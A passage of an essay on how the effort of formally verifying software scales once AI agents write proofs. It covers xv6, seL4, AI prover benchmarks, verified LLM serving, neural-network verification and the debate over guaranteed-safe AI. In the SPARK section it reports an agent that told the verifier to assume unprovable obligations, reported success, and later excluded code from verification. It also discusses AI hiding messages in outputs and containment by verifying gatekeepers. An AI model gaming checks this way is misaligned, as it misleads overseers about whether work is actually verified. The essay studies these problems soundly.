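| Change | Agent time |
|---|---|
| Kernel update, cheapest | 2 minutes |
| Kernel update, median | 35 minutes |
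| Kernel update, most expensive | 12.2 hours |
| All 25 measured kernel updates | 39.5 hours |
| Processor model, fix to address translation and other updates | 10.9 hours |
| Processor model, different treatment of axioms | 1.7 hours |
| Processor model, separate labels for reading instructions and data | 0.8 hours |

The median kernel update took two prompts and changed 2,822 lines of written specifications and proofs. Together, the 25 updates took only 1.8% of the agents' total time. The agents had written scripts to handle most of the changed addresses, so the effort depended largely on whether the meaning of the code had changed. The update that took the longest added a check to the C code, which required a new specification, and also moved most of the kernel's functions. It accounted for almost a third of the time spent on updates.

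In seL4, even a small local optimisation took a person two or three days to re-verify. This comparison makes xv6 look somewhat better than it should, because many of its updates were mechanical. A better comparison would be the effort of adding a feature entangled with the rest of the kernel, such as seL4's reply capabilities, but the xv6 figures don't list such a feature separately.

A good interface can also stop a change from spreading. The original disk model carried out requests in order, but tests showed that QEMU, the emulator xv6 normally runs on, could reorder them. Correcting the model required revising the disk driver's invariant and its proofs. The file-system proofs were unaffected because the driver's specification did not guarantee that writes would happen in order.

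### What still grows when proof lines are cheap

The published data on the xv6 project describe one kernel, mostly at one size, so they don't show how effort grows with size. The project's history of 7,715 commits is public, so someone could measure whether later functions needed more proof or more revisions than earlier ones of similar length.

The mechanism that Cock and colleagues proposed for seL4 could still make the number of proof repairs grow quadratically if new functions keep changing specifications that many existing proofs use. But one decision about a specification can cause many repairs, so the number of decisions might grow only linearly. If agents make the repairs and people make the decisions, computing work would then grow quadratically but human work only linearly. This optimistic case assumes that decisions don't get harder as more parts of the system depend on them. If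 they do, human work will also grow faster than the system.

Quadratic growth in computing work would hardly matter for a kernel only slightly larger than xv6. Doubling the size would quadruple the subscription cost, but the total would still be under $12,000. The wait for proof checking may be a bigger problem, since checking the entire development takes 81 minutes on 24 processor cores and agents have to recheck at least the affected files after each change.

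People also have more to read. The agents' design notes had grown to 165,505 lines, and the researchers missed an important problem that an agent had recorded there. Near the end of the project, the crash recovery theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about recovering a user's files. The researchers learned of this only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

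Nobody has to read most of the proof, or most of the 85,030 lines of function specifications, because Rocq checks that these lead to the final theorem. But somebody has to check that the theorem means what it should. The definitions behind the October console theorem take up 4,627 lines, not counting 21,212 lines for the processor model. Of the 4,627, 1,591 describe the permitted results, mainly what each command may print. That part will grow as users ask for guarantees about more programs, even if the kernel stays the same size.

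## How AI provers fare as programs and proofs grow

The xv6 project shows what agents can do with one kernel at one size. Testing whether they do worse as the work grows requires many tasks of different sizes, which several studies from 2026 provide. Some gave the AI one lemma at a time, and others gave it a whole repository.

### One lemma at a time

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small language model, AutoReal-Prover, on seL4's proofs and tested it on 660 seL4 theorems kept out of the training data. With up to 256 attempts per theorem, it proved 341 (52%). Among the larger groups of theorems, its success rate ranged from 28% for the proof about the C code to 72% for one about capDL.

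The study has no breakdown by proof length, but the 341 successful proofs average only about two steps each (670 in total). Increasing the number of attempts from 5 to 256 raised the success rate only from 37% to 52%.

The researchers also gave the model the definitions and lemmas used in each theorem's human proof. On 105 theorems about invariants, this raised the trained model's score from 24 to 57. Finding the relevant facts presumably gets harder as a development grows, so the test left out one of the main difficulties of working with large developments.

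In *PROMISE*, Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026) sorted 223 seL4 lemmas into three levels of difficulty, and success fell sharply on the harder ones. Using GPT-3.5, a model already several years old, their system proved 85% of the easiest lemmas and 40% of the middle group.

A much stronger model had no such trouble. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested Claude Code, a general coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.7 on all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, the Rocq library that the xv6 proof relies on. For each lemma, they deleted the proof and left the rest of the file in place. The agent could retry up to 30 times, each time with Rocq's error message.

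The model proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt. Each lemma took about five minutes on average, and the slowest took 4.7 hours. The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them, but Kan and colleagues report that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial one-line cases.

Length still mattered for weaker models. Kimi K2.6, an open model, proved all 40 lemmas in a set with short proofs, but took about seven times as long as Opus. When proofs ran beyond roughly 50 lines, it often used up its 30 retries and failed, while Opus wrote proofs of more than 200 lines. So models seem to become unreliable beyond a certain proof length, which is longer for better models.

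The study also offers a rough test of whether splitting a proof saves work. Volunteers are rewriting Iris in Lean, and their version divides the same material into more, smaller lemmas. The table compares three modules.

| | Rocq version | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas | 49 | 72 |
| Proved on the first attempt | 75.5% | 90.3% |
| Average time per lemma | 149 s | 97 s |
| Total time | 2.0 hours | 1.9 hours |

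Kan and colleagues conclude that smaller lemmas are easier for the agent. That is true of each lemma, but the total time was about the same with 72 lemmas as with 49. If the time for a lemma grew with the square of its size, and the lemmas in each set were equal in size, the total would have fallen by about a third. This looks more like linear growth, although the two proof assistants may account for some of the difference.

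In all these tests, somebody had already worked out which lemmas to prove. Finding those lemmas is a large part of verifying a real system, and it was the part the xv6 agents did worst.

### Whole repositories

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) left more of that work to the agents. They translated parts of 43 software repositories into Lean and wrote 2,705 specifications for them. An agent solved a repository only if it proved every specification, and it had to find any helper lemmas itself. In half the runs, it also had to write the code. Each run lasted at most 90 minutes.

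| Agent's model | Solved, writing its own code | Solved, with code provided | Total cost per solved repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | $112 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | $237 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 | $253 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | $356 |

Altogether, 82 of the 344 runs succeeded. The last column includes the cost of failed runs, which is why the most expensive setting was the cheapest per solved repository.

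Ye and colleagues don't compare success with repository size, but they list the result for every repository. Here are the results of the best agent, grouped by number of specifications:

| Specifications | Repositories | Solved, writing its own code | Solved, with code provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–27 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 40–68 | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| 74–203 | 11 | 6 | 6 |

AI provers show no clear decline in performance as programs and proofs grow, but even the larger tasks are small compared with a kernel. Although the largest original repository had 56,887 lines of code, the best agent typically needed only about 65 lines when it wrote its own code, with around 1,100 lines of proof.

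Dependencies between lemmas predicted failure much better. Ye and colleagues took the repositories that the best agent had solved with the code provided and measured how long a chain of helper lemmas each specification's proof needed. They then checked how often the agents proved the same specifications in the other seven sets of runs.

| Helper lemmas needed | Proved, writing own code | Proved, with code provided |
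|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 80% |
| A chain of four or more | 51% | 39% |

Some of this drop may be due to the time limit. Opus and Sonnet never started a proof for about 78% of the specifications they failed.

One of the smallest repositories, a smart contract for a piggy bank, shows that a specification can also be hard because it covers every possible sequence of calls. All four agents, with and without the code provided, proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed on the other six. The 17 concern a single call to the contract, for example that nobody but the owner can smash the piggy bank. The other six concern every state or history that a sequence of calls can produce, for example that the contract's own record of its balance matches the blockchain's whenever no payment is pending. Proving them requires an invariant that every call preserves, like those that dominated the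 work on seL4.

By contrast, three of the four agents completed a linked-list library with 109 specifications. Referring to another module did not by itself make a specification much harder to prove. As with seL4 and xv6, the subject of the specifications matters more than their number.

### What larger tasks cost

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measured cost as well as success. Its system, CoCo-Prover, tracks which lemmas depend on which and adjusts how much computation to spend on each. Using Gemini-3.5-Flash, it solved all 161 problems in a set of single functions, compared with 94% for an ordinary coding agent. On the Vero repositories with the code provided, CoCo-Prover solved up to 26 of 43, while the coding agents solved at most three.

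Ordinary coding agents can do better than this at repository scale, since the best one in the Vero study had solved 25 of the same 43. The two studies used different models and budgets. Yao and colleagues capped spending at $30 per problem in their main evaluation, while the best agent in the Vero study averaged about $69 per repository when the code was provided. So the result depends heavily on the model, the budget and how the system organises the work.

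With Gemini, CoCo-Prover cost about $1.50 per single-function problem solved. On the three repositories that both it and the coding agent solved, CoCo-Prover cost about $8 per repository and the coding agent about $18. Three repositories, probably among the easiest, are too few to show how cost grows with size.

Sharing lemmas saved money even on small problems. When the researchers removed the part of CoCo-Prover that proposes shared lemmas, the cost of 30 single-function problems rose by 42%, and three of them went unsolved.

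### A 20- to 40-fold saving in Ada/SPARK

Philipp (2026), who works at the security company secunet, supervised AI agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada with its own solver-based verifier. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took roughly 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand.

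The estimate rests on one module, FrodoKEM, a key-agreement method meant to resist quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable implementation and proof. Supervising the agents took about six hours, which gives a factor of 40. Including the time spent reviewing and preparing the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20.

Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only". The comparison also covers a fairly weak theorem, that the program has no run-time errors such as overflows or reads outside an array. The saving might be quite different for a proof that the program computes the right result.

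The project's modules differ in size, so they give some idea of how the number of proof obligations grows.

| Module | Thousand lines of code | Proof obligations | Obligations per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash map | 1.8 | 5,039 | 2,800 |
| SSH | 3.8 | 1,190 | 310 |
| IKEv2, for virtual private networks | 6.7 | 2,039 | 300 |
| TLS and a chat client | 15.0 | 3,496 | 230 |
| Certificate authority | 17.3 | 2,696 | 160 |
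| Cryptographic library | 33.1 | 34,820 | 1,050 |

The hash map, whose code a person wrote, and several algorithms in the cryptographic library have proofs of full functional correctness. Most of the other modules are proved only to be free of run-time errors. Again, the property proved matters more than the length of the code.

Two defects remained after the verifier had accepted every proof. In SSH, the agent swapped two inputs when computing the encryption keys. In a test against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted packet failed. In FrodoKEM, the agent always encoded two bits per number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the algorithm. Standard test vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake. The specifications stated neither requirement, so the verifier could not detect either mistake.

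The agent also cheated. When it couldn't prove some obligations, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded code from verification in many places. People have to spend time finding these problems, and a count of proof lines would not include that time.

### Proof length as a measure of effort

Proof length was a useful measure of labour because people write proofs at a fairly steady rate, as Staples and colleagues found in work around seL4. When an AI writes the proof, each line takes very little human time, and the number of lines depends heavily on whether anyone asks for a shorter version. In one example from Kan and colleagues, the agent's first proof was about three times as long as the human one, and a second agent then shortened it to about the same length.

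The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is a far more extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out, there was no paper, only Lean code. Within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to produce two much shorter versions. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, gives these figures:

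| Version | Lines | Files | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | 175,188 | 21 hours on a powerful cloud server |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 801 | – |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 792 | 1–2 hours on an ordinary 12-core computer |

The counts for the two shorter versions exclude comments and blank lines. Sernau says the original has about 15 million lines, which makes the compact version about 200 times shorter.

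Sernau's team had to restructure and rewrite the proof, because deleting unused code could not have achieved this. Volunteers who tried deletion found that they could remove at most about 8% of the code, and their trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the original, but nearly all the rest built the mathematical tools for it.

A few days of rewriting shortened the proof 200-fold, while the theorem stayed the same. If proof length grew with the square of statement size, a difference that large would correspond to a statement about 14 times as large. At the 11,000–15,000 lines per person-year typical of earlier verification teams, the original proof would represent 1,200–1,600 person-years and the compact version 5–7. Neither figure reflects the actual labour, and the shorter proof took more work in total because the team started from the longer one.

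This is a mathematical proof, and few software proofs are likely to shrink as much, though translating the xv6 proof into Lean roughly halved its length.

Proof length also leaves out failed attempts. A two-step proof looks the same whether AutoReal-Prover finds it on its first attempt or its 256th.

The length of the Riemann proof had little effect on how much people had to read to trust it. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts had checked it. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and one independent checker verified the original proof in 28 minutes. Software specifications are rarely this short and familiar.

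### The missing measurements

Tokens and human hours would be better measures of effort than lines of proof, but no study has yet compared either with specification size across similar systems. The xv6 project recorded its tokens but not the researchers' hours. Philipp reports about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees, but only as a combined total for three modules. The Vero study has comparable tasks with fixed specifications, but it reports costs only as totals over all 43 repositories. Its time limit also stops the hardest runs before they finish, so the total work they would need is unknown.

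Researchers could start by computing the statement size of each of the 4,257 Iris lemmas, as Matichuk did for seL4, and comparing it with the time the agent took. That would show whether AI effort per lemma grows quadratically with statement size. For whole systems, they would still need a record of one system at several sizes that includes both tokens and human hours.

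## Systems of a million lines, and AI systems

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, whereas the software in a modern car can run to millions. Nobody has measured how proof effort grows over that range, so any figure for a million lines is an extrapolation that depends heavily on its assumptions.

### Projections from seL4

By 2018, seL4's proofs had grown to over 500,000 lines, about 50 for every line of code. Matichuk expected that a system of 100,000 lines would need tens of millions of lines of proof if proof size grows quadratically. The table extends this calculation to a million lines and adds other assumptions.

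| Assumption | Lines of proof for 100,000 lines of code | Lines of proof for 1,000,000 lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | 5 million | 50 million |
| Quadratic growth | 50 million | 5 billion |
| Separate modules of 10,000 lines | 5 million | 50 million |
| Separate modules of 1,000 lines | 500,000 | 5 million |

Effort grows linearly only if new code doesn't complicate the existing proofs and the team proves as much about each line as it did for seL4. It grows quadratically only if all parts of the larger system interact as closely as the parts of a microkernel do. The last two rows assume modules of equal size, quadratic growth inside each one, and no extra effort for interfaces or interactions between them, so total effort is proportional to module size times system size.

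The estimate also depends on the starting point, because the 500,000 lines include security proofs and other later theorems. The original correctness proof had 165,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Scaled up to a million lines of code, that gives 19 million lines of proof under linear growth and 2.2 billion under quadratic growth. The exponent matters more, because the lemma study's fits don't rule out 1.6 or 2.4, which would change the estimate of 5 billion lines to 0.8 billion or 32 billion.

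The figures for 1,000-line modules are probably a little low, because a quadratic formula predicts very little proof for small modules. For the LionsOS driver and queue library, which total 426 lines, the same formula predicts about 2 lines of proof per line of code. The team needed 3.5, or 5.9 including the interface models, even though a solver automated much of the proof. At 5.9, a million lines of code would need about 6 million lines of proof and models. That is still far below 5 billion, but it leaves out the work of joining the proofs.

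At the pace of most earlier teams, 50 million lines would take 3,300–4,500 person-years, and 5 billion would take a hundred times as many. But at the xv6 project's AI subscription cost per line, 5 billion lines would cost about $12 million.

Checking such a proof could become the bottleneck. At the speed of the xv6 proof, checking 5 billion lines would take almost six months on 24 processor cores. A thousand such machines could finish in about four hours, but only if the proof divides into parts that they can check independently. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann describes plans by the British funding agency ARIA for tools that could handle proofs several orders of magnitude larger than today's. These tools would not need to recheck everything else when a fact is added.

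### Isolating the code that nobody verifies

A different approach is to design the system so that most of its code needs no proof. *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (Klein, 2010) proposed this for systems of a million lines or more. Klein thought full correctness proofs for well-structured code might reach hundreds of thousands of lines within a few years, but not millions. Verifying seL4 had cost just under $350 per line of code, and Klein estimated $230 per line for a similar kernel verified by the same team. At that rate, verifying a million lines would cost $230 million, even if the cost grew only linearly with code size.

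Klein's example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks, A and B, which carry data of different secrecy levels. No data may pass between the networks through the device. It runs two copies of Linux, each with about a million lines. One is a router that carries the traffic, and the other provides a web page where users choose a network. A third program, the Router Manager, has about 2,000 lines of C. Switching from A to B works as follows:

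1. The user requests network B on the web page.
2. The Linux system behind the page checks the request and passes it to the Router Manager.
3. The Router Manager shuts down the current router and wipes the network cards and any memory the router could use.
4. It starts a new router that can reach only the terminal and network B.

For the security proof, the team gave each component one extra bit, which is set once the component may have had access to data from A. The two Linux systems may attempt any operation at any time, and only the kernel restricts them. The team proved that the bit is never set for B's network card. The proof took three to four weeks in Isabelle and does not depend on how Linux works.

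The proof covered a model of the design, so someone still had to verify that the Router Manager's C code behaves like the model. At $230 per line, verifying 2,000 lines would cost about $460,000. The kernel proof costs more, but every system built on seL4 can reuse it.

Klein listed several other missing proofs, some of which the seL4 team later completed:

| Assumed or missing in 2010 | Later progress |
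|---|---|
| The compiler translates the kernel correctly | The team proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code |
| The kernel controls all flows of information | The team proved confidentiality, but a proof about leaks through timing is still in progress |
| Descriptions of who holds which capability match the kernel's specification | The team proved this in 66 person-weeks |
| Trusted programs use the kernel correctly | There is still no formal link between proofs of such programs and the kernel's own proofs |

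The approach has also worked in practice. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, attackers tried to break into real vehicles that contained verified components. Ammann reports that the components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks, even on a manned helicopter. These tests support the approach but do not prove that the whole helicopter is secure. The seL4 website also uses the approach, with the kernel isolating a large Python interpreter from the trusted LionsOS modules.

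Isolation limits what unverified code can damage, but it doesn't make that code work correctly. In Klein's device, an attacker who takes over the Linux system behind the web page could switch networks without permission. The router could drop or alter traffic. Neither attack would move data from A to B, so the theorem would still hold. On the seL4 website, isolation can stop the Python interpreter from reading other programs' memory, but it can't ensure that the interpreter produces the right page.

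Preventing these failures requires moving more code into the trusted part. If a tenth of a million-line system had to be trusted and was as entangled as a kernel, quadratic growth would again give 50 million lines of proof. Isolation therefore works best when the important property depends on a small piece of code. AI systems often lack such a property, because people care about the model's own outputs.

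### Software that serves AI models

The software around a model is easier to specify than the model's behaviour. Donaldson and collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL have started Keystone, a project to build a verified version of the server software that runs a chatbot's model for many users at once. ARIA funds the project through a 2026 call for security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, in which AI does much of the proof work.

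Donaldson points out that this software has an unusually clean specification. A language model is a mathematical function that takes the preceding tokens (words or parts of words) and computes the next one using the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The serving software should compute this function. Real servers add optimisations that make the code much more complicated:

- Paged attention stores intermediate results in small blocks of memory, so that requests of different lengths waste less space.
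- Prefix caching reuses those results when two prompts begin with the same text.
- Continuous batching adds new requests to a running group as soon as others finish.

A bug in prefix caching could give one user intermediate results from someone else's prompt, making the output depend on text that the user never sent. A proof that the server computes the model's mathematical function would rule out this bug, because that function depends only on the weights and the user's own tokens.

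However, such a proof would not rule out every attack. A cached prompt gets a faster response, which could reveal that someone else has used the same text. Proving that one request can't block all the others requires a separate theorem. The specification also needs to allow for rounding, because processors don't compute with exact real numbers.

The specification stays about the same length however many optimisations the server has. In this respect the server resembles a compiler, where effort seems to grow almost linearly because every pass has the same goal. But the optimisations also share memory, so each one may have to preserve invariants about which request can use which block, as in a kernel. Keystone is too new for there to be published measurements showing which pattern dominates.

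Even a complete proof would show only that the server runs the model correctly. If the model's weights lead it to give dangerous advice, a verified server would still deliver that advice.

### Local properties of neural networks

A second approach is to try to prove facts about the network itself. Most of these facts are local, meaning they concern inputs close to a given one. For example, a tool might prove that a network still recognises a particular photo of a stop sign as long as no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range.

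Nobody writes a proof script for this. A tool calculates bounds on the network's output, and if they aren't tight enough, it splits the problem into cases. Here is a tiny network with one input, x, and one output, y:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b
```

Suppose the tool has to prove that y is at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1:

1. Both a and b are at most 1, so y is at most 2. This isn't enough.
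2. If x is at least 0, then b is 0, so y is at most 1.
3. If x is below 0, then a is 0, so y is again at most 1.

One split was enough here, but real networks can have millions of units like a and b, and each unit that the tool can't settle in advance may double the number of cases. With 30 such units, there could be over a billion cases. Better bounds avoid most of the splits, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially, much faster than quadratically.

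The limit is therefore computation, not the labour of writing proofs. Donaldson is less confident that AI will help here than with proof assistants, because a language model cannot reduce the number of cases. It may still help researchers develop better algorithms.

An annual competition gives an idea of the sizes involved. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, including these:

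| Network | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Classifying photos | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| Image generators | Drawing a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | Classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Vision transformers | Classifying small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
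| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |

These networks were in the competition, but the tools may not have solved every problem about them. Each set had a total time limit of six hours. I found no comparable figures for 2026.

The transformers are especially relevant because large language models use the same type of network. These transformers were deliberately kept small, with only two or three layers, because such networks are hard to verify. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the largest of these transformers.

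The number of inputs matters as well as the number of parameters. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so their input can vary in fewer directions. One participating tool, NNV, can also use a statistical method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Local properties are also much weaker than what people usually mean by safety. A proof about one photo does not apply to other photos, and it is unclear which changes to a conversation should count as small. Even if tools could handle a network the size of GPT-3, someone would still have to specify what it should do on new inputs.

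### Proposals for AI with proved safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework for proving that an AI system's behaviour is safe. A world model describes what the AI's outputs could cause, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

One set of problems from the competition resembles this on a very small scale. A neural network with only 275 parameters controls a simulated drone in two dimensions, and the goal is to prove that the drone settles into a stable state. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, much like an amount of energy. If the number always falls, the drone must settle. Another small neural network, trained to approximate the real equations, simulates the drone's physics, so the proof is about the approximation.

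*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, explains how an imperfect world model can still support a useful guarantee. The model can give ranges instead of exact predictions, as long as the ranges include everything that can really happen.

Suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank that must never exceed 50 °C. In the world model, the heater raises the temperature by 1–3 degrees per minute, and the temperature never rises when the heater is off.

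1. The tank is at 44 °C, and the AI proposes two minutes of heating. The temperature can reach at most 44 + 2 × 3 = 50 °C, so the verifier approves.
2. If the AI had proposed three minutes, the temperature could reach 53 °C, so the verifier would refuse. The real rise might be only 1.5 degrees per minute, in which case three minutes would have been safe. Such unnecessary refusals are the price of a cautious model.
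3. A monitor checks the temperature every minute. If it reads 49 °C after the first minute, the rise was 5 degrees, so the model is wrong. The monitor switches the heater off.

The guarantee can fail even with the monitor. If the temperature rose by 7 degrees in the first minute, it would already be 51 °C at the first check.

The verifier can also let the AI continue one minute at a time instead of approving a long plan. It can allow another minute whenever the tank is at 47 °C or below, because switching off the heater remains a safe backup. The post uses this idea to answer the objection that proofs will cover only short periods. The system can use an AI controller that is too complicated to verify over a long period, as long as it can always return to a simpler controller in time.

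Another worry is that a very capable AI might hide something dangerous in a solution that passes the check. The post suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give that solution or give none, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Only one list satisfies all five conditions of the full sorting specification, but most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions. For these problems, the post suggests a weaker rule that limits the AI's freedom to choose among the solutions.

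Max Tegmark makes a more ambitious proposal in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and Steve Omohundro want systems in which certain harms are impossible under the laws of physics, so that even a superintelligent adversary could not cause them.

### Can anyone write the world model and the specification?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that people should be very sceptical of claims that proofs will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Dickson's main objection is that such a guarantee would apply only to a simplified model of the world. For example, the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars came with guarantees about the program, but none that the landing would succeed. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that this approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world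 model matches reality, and would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Defenders of the proposal reply that a model can be accurate without being detailed. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of checking whether a virus could infect people. Dickson thought this would require simulating a whole human body, but the post suggests comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone.

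This would greatly reduce the size of the model, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It still depends on reliable predictions about very many protein pairs. It also covers only infection, so DNA that codes for a poison could pass the test.

The specification may be a harder problem than the model. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Every request the program sends might look normal. A proof would need to cover all the other systems the program could reach, including their undiscovered bugs.

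In the same discussion, Omohundro argues for designing systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. For the database, this would mean proving that the server handles every possible request safely. With 1,000 programs and 50 servers, proving each program harmless to each server takes 50,000 proofs, while proving each server safe against any program takes 50. The specification also becomes much clearer, because it describes what one server should do.

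That is a good answer for software that someone can replace with a verified version, but it is less convincing for the rest of the world, where people can't redesign every possible target. Another commenter points out that an AI with harmful goals might build what it needs outside any protected infrastructure.

The defenders accept some of these limits. In the post, they describe natural language as too open-ended for formal safety specifications, and they don't consider the approach promising for chatbots. They recommend it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They also say the approach aims only to contain an AI while people use its outputs, not to change its goals.

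ARIA has also changed its plans. In 2024, it hoped its Safeguarded AI programme would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. By May 2026, ARIA thought international agreement was less likely to come in time. Ammann, who directs the programme, says it now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools, because AI in general had improved faster than expected.

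### What measurements of proof size add to the dispute

Both sides largely agreed that AI would help with writing proofs, and the xv6 project and the tests of AI provers support this. Dickson objected that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification.

A large world model could also make the proof longer. The theorem about the tank depends on every definition in the model, and if proof size grew with the square of the number of definitions, a model with 100 times as many would need 10,000 times as much proof. But the lemma study covered software and included nothing comparable to a model of an economy or a human body, so applying its result here is a guess at best.

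The same study gives some support to the argument for simple models, since statement size correlated more closely with proof length when it excluded definitions that the proof never used. A proof about the tank depends on how fast the temperature can rise, but not on which chemicals are inside. If engineers can find a limit on how fast it rises, they can leave most of the details out of the model.

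Software projects already use small world models, and even these cause problems. The LionsOS model of a single network card is longer than the code verified with it, and the xv6 team had to correct its model of the disk. Both teams could compare their models with a device or an emulator. A model of a national electricity grid would be harder to test this way, and a model of how people respond to an AI's advice would be harder still.

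Measurements of proof size can't show whether a model is accurate. If a proof assumes that the tank heats up by at most 3 degrees per minute, but the tank actually heats up by 7, the proof stays the same length and the checker still accepts it. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and ARIA is funding tools that would show them edge cases and counterexamples. Nobody seems to have measured how this human effort grows with the size of the model.
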